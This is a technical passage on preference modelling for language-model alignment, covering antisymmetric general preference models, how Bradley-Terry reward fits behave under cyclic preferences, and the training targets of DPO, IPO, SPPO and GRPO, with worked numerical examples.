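Step 3 uses the skew-symmetric (or antisymmetric) operator, a fixed matrix that turns each point by 90 degrees, from (a, b) to (−b, a). The model takes the inner product of the turned point with the other response's point, which gives the score ab' − ba'. Swapping the responses changes the sign of this score, whereas the inner product without the turn, aa' + bb', measures similarity and would stay the same. Since σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), GPM's probabilities are complementary for any weights, even before training. A response compared with itself scores zero, which gives a probability of 0.5.

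Training uses the usual logistic loss but replaces the difference between two rewards with s(y⁺, y⁻) divided by a fixed constant. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which there is one plane and every response y has the point (r(y), 1), so that ab' − ba' equals r(y) − r(y').

Points on a circle of radius 1 show how a cycle can arise. If each point is described by its angle θ, then ab' − ba' equals sin(θ' − θ), so a response beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it. Suppose A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each is 120 degrees behind the one it beats. The score in each comparison is sin 120° = 0.87, which with a weight of 1 gives each response a 70% chance of beating the next. Over a short arc, sin(θ' − θ) is nearly proportional to θ' − θ, so the angles behave like ordinary scores. A cycle appears only when the responses spread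 around the whole circle.

The running example's unequal probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 require points at different distances from the centre. At the same three angles, lengths of 0.88 for A, 1.83 for B and 0.53 for C reproduce the three log-odds. But Zhang and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1 to keep training stable, and with that constraint one plane cannot represent the example. Three points on one circle can form a cycle only if the largest score is smaller than the sum of the other two, and here the largest is 1.39 while the others add up to 1.25. Adding a second plane solves the problem because each embedding's unused length can go there, and the model can give that plane a weight of zero.

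Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2K numbers are enough to represent any antisymmetric table of scores for K responses. This guarantee is limited because the vectors must grow with the number of responses. The GPMs they tested on a standard benchmark used between 2 and 8 numbers per response, although the prompts have an unlimited number of possible responses. A GPM of fixed size still restricts the complexity of preference cycles, but this restriction does not affect complementarity.

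### Cost, and models that read both responses together

The main practical argument for GPM is that it needs little compute. Running the language model over a text takes the most compute. To compare 16 responses with one another, a scalar reward model needs 16 runs, one per response. GPM also needs 16, followed by some arithmetic on short vectors for each of the 120 pairs.

The other common way to model cyclic preferences is to give a language model both responses together and have it predict the winner, as Munos and colleagues do. Such a model can represent cycles because it evaluates each pair separately, but comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 runs. For K responses, the number of runs grows as K² for this kind of model, compared with K for a scalar model or GPM.

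A model that takes both responses as input together does not guarantee complementarity. Language models process text in order, so the first and second responses go through different computations. Developers usually shuffle the order in the training data, but Zhang and colleagues report that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. For example, the model might give y a 0.8 chance of winning when y comes first and y' a 0.3 chance when y' comes first, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

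A simple fix is to run both orders and average the results. The first order gives y a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the average is 0.75 for y and 0.25 for y'. The averaged model is complementary by construction, but comparing every pair of 16 responses now takes 240 runs. A more general model can therefore still have this symmetry. Whether it does depends on its architecture, and the most flexible architecture is the one that needs this correction.

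### Models that separate scores from cycles

GPM does not distinguish the score part of a preference from the cyclic part, since one plane can represent either. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that this is a problem when a prompt has both a cycle and a response that is better than everything in it. If we add a response D to the example, and most raters prefer it to each of A, B and C, a GPM with one plane must place all three less than half a turn ahead of D, because D beats only responses in that range. But responses within half a turn of one another cannot form a cycle, because each one beats all those ahead of it. In Huang and colleagues' synthetic tests, a GPM with one plane failed to learn the cycle.

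Two planes can represent both the cycle and D's advantage, using one plane for each. Huang and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that can't be represented together with a response like D. Their proof doesn't establish this. It places the members of the cycle at the same angles in every plane and shows that D can't then be added, but a single plane could produce the same scores for the cycle, leaving the other planes free for D.

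The claim does hold for other cycles if GPM has to reproduce the scores exactly. Take five responses arranged in a circle, each of which beats the next two by the same margin. With two planes, the scores of any sixth response against these five must add up to zero, so it cannot beat them all. The limitation is narrower than the theorem suggests, because a model that only has to predict the winner of each pair can adjust the margins.

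Huang and colleagues' remedy is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, or HRC, which adds an ordinary reward to GPM's score:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + (GPM score of y against y').

One language model produces both the reward and the embedding, so compute still grows with the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. D can now beat every response in the cycle by having a large reward, although Huang and colleagues clip rewards to a fixed range, which limits that advantage. Both terms change sign when the responses swap places, so HRC is complementary too.

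The extra term also lets HRC fit the running example. A GPM with one plane and embeddings of length 1 could not reproduce the probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. HRC can reproduce them if it uses the scores from the log-odds split (0.33, −0.18 and −0.15) as rewards and places A, B and C at equal distances around the circle with a weight of 1.02. The circle then contributes 0.88 to the log-odds on each edge, and the differences between rewards account for the rest.

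In that solution the reward is exactly the score part and the GPM term is exactly the cyclic part. The GPM term is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average to zero, so that no response gains from it overall. Training does not guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two terms. When Huang and colleagues checked a trained model with one plane, the average embedding was about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53 on a scale where 1 would mean that all the embeddings coincide. They acknowledge that the GPM term may therefore carry some of the transitive signal. So the learned reward r(y) cannot be assumed to be the score part of the raters' preferences, and HRC's advantage over GPM may come as much from making scores easier to learn as from truly separating the two parts.

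Okahara and colleagues enforce the separation in a statistical model for a fixed set of competitors, which they apply to dominance contests between animals. The log-odds for each pair are the sum of a score difference, a cyclic term and the effect of known attributes of the pair, such as a difference in size. Linear constraints keep these parts from overlapping, so the score and cyclic parts are those defined by the Hodge decomposition. The cyclic part has many more dimensions than the scores, so a prior pulls it towards zero unless the data support it. The fitted model also gives the probability that the true preferences satisfy strong, moderate or weak stochastic transitivity.

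This precision depends on repeated comparisons among the same competitors. Preference datasets for language models rarely include these, and a model for a fixed set of competitors cannot rate a new response. HRC can, but its split is only approximate.

Umer and colleagues keep GPM as it is but treat its planes separately. For each prompt, their method samples a group of responses and computes, in every plane, each response's average score against the rest of the group. Because the scores are antisymmetric, these averages add up to zero across the group. The method then rescales each plane before combining them, so that no single plane dominates the training signal. They describe the three planes of a model trained on one public dataset as roughly matching helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. Any of these aspects of quality can contain both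 a ranking and a cycle.

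## What a single reward score learns when preferences are not Bradley-Terry

Most preference training still fits one score per response, with exceptions such as GPM and HRC. When raters' preferences contain a cycle, the fitting still returns scores, and they look no different from scores fitted to preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. What the scores measure depends on the loss and on which pairs the dataset contains.

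### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Suppose raters prefer y to y' with probability p and the reward model predicts q. The average logistic loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the entropy of the raters' choice, which no model can reduce. KL(p ‖ q) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities p and q. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* applies this split to a whole dataset. The training loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model that minimizes this average, which is called the KL projection of the true preferences.

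In the running example (0.8 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A), suppose the dataset has the three pairs equally often. The scores stop changing when the model predicts as many wins for each response as it actually has. A wins 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 of its two comparisons on average, while B and C win 0.9 each. B and C therefore get equal scores, and A's lead a over both satisfies 2σ(a) = 1.2, so a = log 1.5, or about 0.41.

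This model gives A a 0.6 chance against each of the others and gives B and C even chances against each other. Its prediction is off by 0.2 on every pair, and it predicts the wrong majority for A against C. The three errors go in the same direction around the cycle and equal the cyclic part of the margins computed earlier (the match is exact here because B and C tie). The average loss is 0.680. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.693, and the true probabilities would give 0.595, so the scores achieve about a seventh of the possible reduction in loss.

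More labels do not close that gap. The same paper tested this on synthetic preferences that violate Bradley-Terry but have a known closest Bradley-Terry model. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the scores relative to that model fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for a dataset of the same size that followed Bradley-Terry.

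### A sufficient condition for an exact fit

The paper also identifies a kind of data that a Bradley-Terry model can always represent exactly. For a given prompt, suppose one process generates the preferred responses and another generates the rejected ones, and the two are independent. Let p₊(y) and p₋(y) be the chances that they produce y. Among the records that contain both y and y', the share in which y is the preferred one is

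P(y ≻ y') = p₊(y)p₋(y') / (p₊(y)p₋(y') + p₊(y')p₋(y)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)).

Independence is sufficient for an exact fit but not necessary. In the Paris example, every record contains the same two answers, so the preferred and rejected answers are fully dependent, yet a score gap of 1.39 fits exactly. Under the paper's converse, if Bradley-Terry fits, then some dataset with independent draws has the same preference probabilities, but the actual data need not be independent. In one such dataset for the Paris answers, the preferred response is the fuller answer two times in three, and the rejected response is the fuller answer one time in three. Among its records with two different answers, the fuller one wins 80% of the time.

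This makes the condition a poor test for misspecification. The paper suggests that strong dependence is a warning sign, for instance when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. But, as with the Paris answers, scores can still fit such a pair if neither response appears in any other comparison.

Preferences can also meet the condition without any raters. A developer could pair the outputs of a strong model with those of a weak one, always mark the strong model's output as preferred, and obtain exact Bradley-Terry preferences. The score would then measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce a given response.

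### The same raters, different pairs

"Exact" applies only to the pairs in the dataset. If we leave one pair out of the A, B, C example, there is no cycle, and scores can match the remaining two pairs exactly. In the table, we set the lowest score in each row to zero.

| Pairs in the dataset | Fitted scores | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | A 0.41, B 0, C 0 | – | – |
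| A-B and B-C | A 2.23, B 0.85, C 0 | P(A ≻ C) = 0.90 | 0.4 |
| B-C and C-A | B 1.25, C 0.41, A 0 | P(B ≻ A) = 0.78 | 0.2 |
| C-A and A-B | C 1.79, A 1.39, B 0 | P(C ≻ B) = 0.86 | 0.3 |

Each response ranks first in one of the last three rows, although the raters' preferences are the same throughout. The loss in those rows is also as low as any model could make it. Testing the reward model on more comparisons of the same two pairs would not reveal the error, because it is entirely in the pair that nobody compared.

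Developers often sample both responses from one policy. This cannot produce a dataset with exactly two of the three pairs, but it can come close. If the policy gives B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, only one in 37 comparisons between different responses pairs A with C. The fitted scores are then 1.23 for A, 0 for B and −0.72 for C. If the policy instead gives C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, the scores are 0.71 for B, 0 for C and −0.28 for A, so the change in policy moves A from first place to last.

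Munos and colleagues prove that if the fitted Bradley-Terry model mispredicts even one pair, some other sampling policy over the same responses leads to different score gaps. Their proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted win rate against the sampling policy equals its actual win rate. If the model mispredicts y against y' and the policy starts to produce y' more often, the actual and predicted win rates of y shift by different amounts. The old scores then no longer make the two rates equal, so training has to change them.

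If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the choice of pairs affects only how many labels are needed to estimate the scores precisely. With enough labels, any set of comparisons that links all the responses leads to the same score gaps. If preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, different mixes of pairs can lead to different score gaps, however many labels there are. Collecting new comparisons from an updated policy can therefore change the quantity that the reward model estimates.

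### Scores as average win rates

The fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of beating a response from the sampling policy. This is because, under Bradley-Terry, a response's predicted win rate against any fixed set of opponents rises with its score, and the predicted and actual win rates agree at the best fit. The average is called the Borda score, after a voting rule that ranks candidates in an equivalent way.

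Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for pairs chosen uniformly at random. They assume unlimited data and a score that can take any value for each response, and they add a small penalty on squared scores so that a solution always exists. The argument from Munos and colleagues' balance condition extends the ranking to any policy that draws the two responses independently, but not to arbitrary sets of pairs. In the last row of the table, A and C both win 60% of their comparisons, but C's score is 0.41 higher because half of A's comparisons are against B, which is easy to beat and is never compared with C.

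A response with a high average win rate may not have a high average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. A few would benefit greatly from hearing about it. Responses that mention the grant lose most comparisons and so get a low score, even though mentioning it would do more good on average.

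This problem is separate from misspecification. With only two possible answers, a Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons perfectly but can still rank the answers in the wrong order by average benefit. No other method could do better from the same data, because a label records which answer a user preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can recover the order of average benefits in every case, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that standard training does recover it if the differences between users act like independent noise that has the same distribution for every response, and that distribution is not too oddly shaped.

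Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of merging two standards on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the prompts. The figure was 4% with only harmlessness labels and 25% with both. The combined model was not given the standard behind each label. The experiment measures the effect of combining two standards into one score, but it does not isolate the Borda rule as the cause. When the researchers instead predicted a distribution of scores for each response and judged the response by the low end, one version of the method reduced the 25% figure to 13%.

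### When the fitted score respects majorities

A natural requirement is that a response that beats every other by majority vote gets the highest score. Such a response is called a Condorcet winner in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. A stronger requirement is that the scores follow a ranking whenever all the pairwise majorities agree with it.

Reward training can give the highest score to the wrong response even when one response beats every other by majority vote and the majority preferences contain no cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which raters prefer response D to E and D to F with probability 0.6 each, and E to F with probability 0.88. The majorities therefore rank the responses D, E, F. But if each pair is compared once, D wins an average of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 comparisons, while E wins 0.4 + 0.88 = 1.28.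 With equal numbers of each pair, the fitted scores are 0.98 for D, 1.11 for E and 0 for F. E comes first because it beats F by a much wider margin than D does.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF works well in practice, even though it can fail such basic requirements, because developers usually collect only one label per pair. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, each preference in the data is 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is proportional to the number of opponents it beat. A response that beat all the others has the most wins, so reward training ranks it first. (Its score would grow without limit during training unless something like the penalty on squared scores limited it.) Likewise, if the labels agree with a complete ranking, the scores follow that ranking.

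This guarantee applies to the Condorcet winner of the labels, which may differ from that of the population. In Xing's example, if D is compared once with E and once with F, both labels favour D with probability 0.36. In the other 64% of such datasets, D is not the Condorcet winner of the labels, so the guarantee does not cover it. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. If it effectively pools labels from similar comparisons, it again fits probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.88, and E can again score higher than D. The theorem may explain some of RLHF's success on individual prompts, but it gives less assurance that RLHF follows the preferences of a population.

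Xiao and colleagues propose that developers who collect several labels per pair replace those labels with one majority-vote label. Training then ranks responses by how many majorities they win, which is known as the Copeland rule, and correctly puts D first. However, this ignores the size of each majority. In the running example, A, B and C each win one majority, so all three would get the same score even though A wins its majority by 80 to 20.

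### Uneven attention

Xing's example also offers an explanation for such preferences. Raters may agree on what makes a response good but notice it more easily in some comparisons than in others. For each pair, Xing models the log-odds of the raters' choice as

default + attention × (difference in true reward).

The default covers habits such as favouring the first response or a familiar format. The attention multiplier is low when the relevant difference takes effort to find, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. In the example, the true rewards of D, E and F are 2, 1 and 0, and the defaults are zero. Attention is 0.4 for D against E, 0.2 for D against F and 2 for E against F. The log-odds are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 2, which give the probabilities above. Xing motivates this formula with an economic theory of costly attention but does not derive it from that theory.

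Xing applies the test from the Hodge decomposition, under which scores fit exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared pairs. Going from D to E to F and back to D gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no scores fit exactly. If every pair received equal attention, the log-odds would pass the test, because equal attention only multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. They generally fail when attention is uneven, even if the majority is correct on every pair.

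Scores can pass the test without measuring quality. If raters give a fixed bonus to responses in a familiar format, the bonuses cancel around every cycle, and the reward model treats format as part of the reward. Xing also proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. Any rewards can fit the data if the defaults can differ freely from pair to pair. An even split between two responses could mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters tend to miss. A general preference model cannot tell these cases apart either, because it learns from the same labels.

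Xing also estimates how much a single score loses. When preferences are close to even, the KL divergence of the best fit is about one-eighth of the average squared cyclic part of the log-odds. For A, B and C, whose preferences are not especially even, this rule gives 0.097 nats, and the actual value is 0.085 nats. In votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing finds a loss of 0.0034 bits (about 0.002 nats) per comparison, part of which is sampling noise. By this measure, the running example is far more cyclic than the Arena votes.

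### The cost in average benefit

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much worse off reward training can leave users. In their model, every user follows Bradley-Terry. A user who values y at u(y) and y' at u(y'), both between 0 and 1, prefers y with probability σ(b(u(y) − u(y'))), where b reflects how reliably people choose what they value more. Users have different values, and an average of logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve, so their pooled preferences generally do not follow Bradley-Terry.

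A method's distortion is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If the policy can move any distance from the reference policy, RLHF has a distortion of at least roughly b when b is large, and at most roughly b²/4. A Nash policy has a distortion of about b/2. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user supplies only one comparison, so some of the loss comes from the labels themselves.

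RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in b when KL divergence from the reference policy is limited. Gölz and colleagues' construction, roughly, has three responses U, V and W. Take b = 10, and suppose 99.98% of users value W at 1, U at 0.1 and V at 0, while the remaining 0.02% value V at 1 and the others at 0. On average U is worth 500 times as much as V, and it wins 73% of direct comparisons with V. But if U and V each make up only one in 50,000 of the sampled responses, nearly all their comparisons are against W. V gets the higher score because it beats W 0.025% of the time, thanks to the few users who want it, while U beats W only 0.022% of the time.

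If the reference policy almost never produces W, the KL limit restricts the choice to U and V, and RLHF chooses V. Comparisons between U and V were rare in the training data, so the reward model fit them less accurately, even though RLHF's choice here depends on them.

These are worst cases, and the populations behind them are contrived. The exponential result also needs comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy, which is closer to common practice. They also show that no bound in terms of b exists for RLHF if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Their guarantee for Nash policies holds with or without independent draws.

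### DPO with a limited policy

Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF, so their results apply to both. The equivalence requires a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. If the policy cannot, DPO has a second source of error, which can appear even when the raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Suppose the true rewards are 1.39 for A, 0 for B and 0.41 for C. Raters then prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.4, in line with Bradley-Terry. Let β be 1, and let the reference policy give all three responses equal probability. Now suppose the policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its design makes the log-odds of A over B and of B over C both equal to θ. No value of θ matches both preferences. DPO has to predict the same probability for both pairs, so it settles on their weighted average:

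- If 90% of the comparisons are A against B and 10% are B against C, σ(θ) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and A becomes the most probable response.
- If the proportions are reversed, σ(θ) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, and A becomes the least probable response, at 26%, although it has the highest reward.

RLHF with a separate and sufficiently flexible reward model would recover the true rewards from either dataset. It would then search for the best policy the design allows. In both cases, that policy makes A more probable than it was at the start.

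This failure resembles the one in the A, B, C cycle. In both cases, DPO finds the closest available model in KL divergence, and the result depends on which pairs are common. A more flexible policy would fix the example with θ but not the cycle, because one score per response cannot represent a cycle. A separate reward model that is too simple has the same weakness as the limited policy.

### What is left of the shared score

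The mechanical part of meaning 2 still holds when preferences are not Bradley-Terry. The gradients are still equal and opposite and the link function is still symmetric, because neither property depends on what the raters prefer.

When preferences are not Bradley-Terry, a response's score depends on which pairs raters saw. In the table above, A's lead over B is 0.41, 1.39 or −1.25 depending on the pairs, although 80% of raters prefer A to B in every case. Like a chess rating, the score is meaningful only relative to a pool of opponents, which here is whatever the developer sampled. A model of P(y ≻ y') avoids this in principle, because the correct probability for a pair does not depend on how often other pairs appear. Munos and colleagues give this as one reason for seeking a Nash policy instead of a reward.

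## Equal and opposite training targets for the winner and the loser

A comparison label records only which response won. A training method has to turn that outcome into numbers, and many methods use +c for the preferred response and −c for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model cannot justify this choice, because its scores no longer fit the +c/−c pattern once raters compare three responses. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) each produce equal and opposite numbers in a different way, without relying on Bradley-Terry.

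### IPO: counting each label in both orders

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a goal that doesn't mention scores. The policy should win as often as possible against μ, the policy that produced the compared responses, while staying close to the reference policy. It maximises

P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where τ has the role that β had earlier. This is the RLHF objective with the win rate P(y ≻ μ) in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form: π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ).

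Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and h(y, y') for the gap ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'). The normalising constant cancels in the gap, and at the optimum

h(y, y') = (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ)) / τ.

A dataset contains labels instead of win rates. IPO therefore replaces the difference in win rates with a label that is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, and minimises the squared error. Each comparison counts twice. With the winner first, the label is 1 and the gap is h = h(y⁺, y⁻). With the loser first, the label is 0 and the gap is −h. The two squared errors add up to

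(h − 1/τ)² + (−h)² = 2(h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant.

One order of the two responses pulls h towards 1/τ and the other pulls it towards 0, so the target is halfway between, at 1/(2τ). The calculation uses complementarity, which makes a win in one order a loss in the other, and h's change of sign when the responses swap. It does not use a link function or a score for the raters' preferences.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that replacing the difference in win rates with a label changes the loss only by a constant if y and y' are independent draws from μ, even though the labels for a given pair average P(y ≻ y'), which is a different number. The result holds because h is a term for y minus a term for y', and the labels affect each term only through how its response does on average against random opponents.

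In the A, B, C example, the preferences form a cycle: raters prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with 0.7 and C to A with 0.6. The average IPO targets are therefore 0.3/τ for A's gap over B, 0.2/τ for B's over C and −0.1/τ for A's over C. No policy can match all three, since the first two gaps determine the third. If μ is uniform, the least-squares solution ties B and C and puts A 0.1/τ above them. These are the scores from the Hodge decomposition of the margins, divided by τ. The cyclic part averages out, so IPO has a well-defined solution for cyclic preferences even though it can't represent the cycle.

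The result depends on independent draws. If the dataset contains only A against B and B against C, IPO fits both gaps exactly and puts A 0.5/τ above C, although 60% of raters prefer C to A. A reward model makes the same kind of error.

A finite target is useful in practice when labels are unanimous. If y wins every comparison with y', DPO widens the gap without limit, while IPO stops at 1/(2τ). With two responses and a uniform reference policy, IPO gives y a probability of 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.993 when τ is 0.1. In a toy experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared each pair among three responses once, with labels that agreed on a ranking. DPO learned to always give the top response for every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large.

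Another of their toy experiments is less convincing. Three responses form a cycle in which the first beats the second 99% of the time, and a fourth response beats each of the three 75% of the time. They report that with τ at 0.1, IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate. But with many evenly spread comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, which is 0.69 for the fourth and 0.50 for the first. The 99% win rate alone therefore cannot explain DPO's choice, and something about the sample or the training run probably contributed.

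### SPPO: a separate target for each response

IPO fixes only the gap between two log-ratios. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, give each response a target of its own. SPPO trains in rounds, and in each round the current policy π_t supplies both the responses and the opponents. The ideal update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t,

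where η sets the size of the step and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the multiplicative-weights update, a standard method for solving two-player games. Taking logarithms gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

DPO and IPO remove Z_t by subtracting one response's equation from another's. SPPO keeps the equations separate and replaces log Z_t with η/2, so the target for each log-ratio is η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2). Training minimises the squared distance to this target. With only one label, the estimated win rates are 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, so their targets are +η/2 and −η/2.

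We can compare the two losses directly. Let a be the winner's log-ratio divided by η, and b the loser's. In these units, Wu and colleagues write the IPO loss as (a − b − 1)² and the SPPO loss for one labelled pair as (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)². Expanding the squares shows that

(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)².

The SPPO loss is therefore half the IPO loss plus a penalty when the winner's and loser's log-ratios are not equal and opposite. Swapping the winner and loser leaves this penalty unchanged, so it does not depend on which response raters prefer. It comes entirely from replacing log Z_t with η/2.

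That replacement is accurate only when the step size η is small. Z_t is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over the policy's own responses. Under complementarity, a policy beats itself half the time, so the win rates in the exponent average 1/2. The exponential is convex, so log Z_t is at least η/2. Because the win rates lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma also bounds log Z_t above by η/2 + η²/8. At η = 0.1, the error is at most 0.00125, while the targets can be as large as 0.05.

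Wu and colleagues used η = 1,000. In the A, B, C example with a uniform policy, log Z_t is then about 566, but SPPO uses η/2, which is 500. The exact update raises A's probability from one third to nearly one, which increases its log-probability by 1.1, and lowers the log-probabilities of B and C by 99. SPPO's targets for these changes are +67 for A and −33 for B and C. A cannot reach +67 because its probability would have to exceed one. A long response from a language model can be improbable enough to gain that much, but the targets still can't all hold at once, because the probabilities would sum to far more than one. Since log Z_t is never below η/2, the error always makes SPPO's targets too high.

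In an appendix, Wu and colleagues justify using η/2 for log Z_t with two extreme cases. If a coin flip decides which response in each pair always wins, log Z_t approaches η/2 as the number of sampled responses grows. If the responses have a strict ranking, log Z_t is 0.54η at η = 1 but nearly η at η = 1,000. They chose η/2 partly because intransitive preferences motivated the paper. They add that the constant need not be exact and that developers could tune it. The coin-flip argument needs many samples, but the experiments used five. With five responses and η = 1,000, the same formula gives about 700 or more, compared with η/2 = 500, unless every response wins exactly two of its four comparisons.

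Their experiments give some evidence on whether exact symmetry matters. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from a model based on Mistral 7B and trained on the best and the worst, as ranked by a small preference model called PairRM. They estimated each one's win rate against all five, so the two targets could differ in size. For instance, win rates of 0.8 and 0.35 give targets of +0.3η and −0.15η. In one variant, they estimated the win rates from the selected pair alone, which makes the targets exactly equal and opposite if PairRM's two probabilities for the pair sum to one. After three rounds, the main version won 28.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length, and the variant won 28.3%. Exact symmetry seems to have made little difference on this benchmark, although the variant's targets also differed in size from the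 main version's.

The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues' own versions of DPO and IPO rose from 17.1% to 22.3% and 20.1%, respectively, after three rounds. An outside DPO model trained with the same preference model reached 26.4%, so tuning may explain much of SPPO's lead over DPO.

### GRPO with two samples

GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt and gives each one a reward. It then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result, called the advantage, determines how hard training pushes that response up or down. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* works out the case of two responses. If their rewards are r and r', with r larger, the mean lies halfway between them. The winner is (r − r')/2 above it, the loser is the same distance below, and the standard deviation is also (r − r')/2. The advantages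 are therefore +1 and −1, whether the rewards differ by a hair or by a hundred. Equal rewards give zero by convention. (Some software computes the standard deviation with a divisor of one less than the group size, which gives ±0.71.)

Normalisation alone produces this symmetry, without a model of preferences. It also changes what the algorithm optimises. Suppose each response's reward is a roll of one of the earlier dice, where die A beats die B two times in three despite its lower average. In groups of two, A's average advantage against B is 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3, so GRPO favours A. In a very large group, the advantage approaches the reward minus the policy's average reward, divided by a common standard deviation, so B does better because its average is higher. The group size therefore determines whether GRPO favours winning often or having a high average. With rewards this random, the win rates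 can even be cyclic.

### What a label of ±1/2 estimates

Suppose response y meets an opponent y' and receives +1/2 for a win and −1/2 for a loss. Its average label against that opponent is

½ P(y ≻ y') − ½ (1 − P(y ≻ y')) = P(y ≻ y') − 1/2.

If the opponent is drawn at random from π, a single label of ±1/2 is a crude but unbiased estimate of y's centred win rate, P(y ≻ π) − 1/2. The opposite label is also correct for the opponent, because complementarity makes P − 1/2 antisymmetric. This holds even if the preferences are cyclic or fit no scores. GRPO's advantages of ±1 estimate twice the centred win rate, 2P(y ≻ π) − 1.

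The same labels appear inside DPO, even though its derivation starts from Bradley-Terry. For a margin m, here the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's,

−log σ(m) = −m/2 + log(e^{m/2} + e^{−m/2}).

The second term doesn't change if the winner and loser swap places. The label therefore affects the loss only through −m/2, which pushes the winner's implicit reward up and the loser's down with a constant gradient of magnitude 1/2. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, prove the population version of this result. When both responses are independent draws from μ, the DPO loss splits into a part that weights each response's log-probability by P(y ≻ μ) − 1/2 and a regulariser that does not depend on preferences. IPO's squared loss splits in the same way, but the hinge and exponential losses do not, because a label's effect on them depends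 on the current margin.

For A, B and C, the centred win rates depend on who the opponents are.

| Policy that supplies the opponents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | +0.067 | −0.033 | −0.033 |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | +0.02 | −0.22 | +0.06 |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | −0.05 | +0.13 | −0.01 |

The values in each row average to zero when weighted by that row's policy. Under Bradley-Terry, the values would also change with the policy, but their order would stay the same. Here the order changes too. Each of the three responses ranks first or ties for last, or comes close, in at least one row, and A's target changes sign. A method that trains on these values must therefore re-estimate them as the policy changes.

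The estimate is unbiased only if the opponent is random. Many developers instead sample several responses and keep the best and worst as the winner and loser. Suppose we draw three responses from the uniform policy over A, B and C and rank them by their average win rate within the group, breaking ties at random. Whenever the group contains one of each, A comes first and receives +1/2. Over all possible groups, the labels average +0.15 for A and about −0.09 for B and C, instead of +0.067 and −0.033. Selection also discards how close the contest was, so a response that barely leads its group gets the same label as one that wins every comparison.

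SPPO avoids part of this problem by using estimated win rates as targets instead of ±1/2, though it also trains on the best and worst of five responses. Some bias remains because a response is more likely to rank first when the others in its group are weak.

### When the zero point is free

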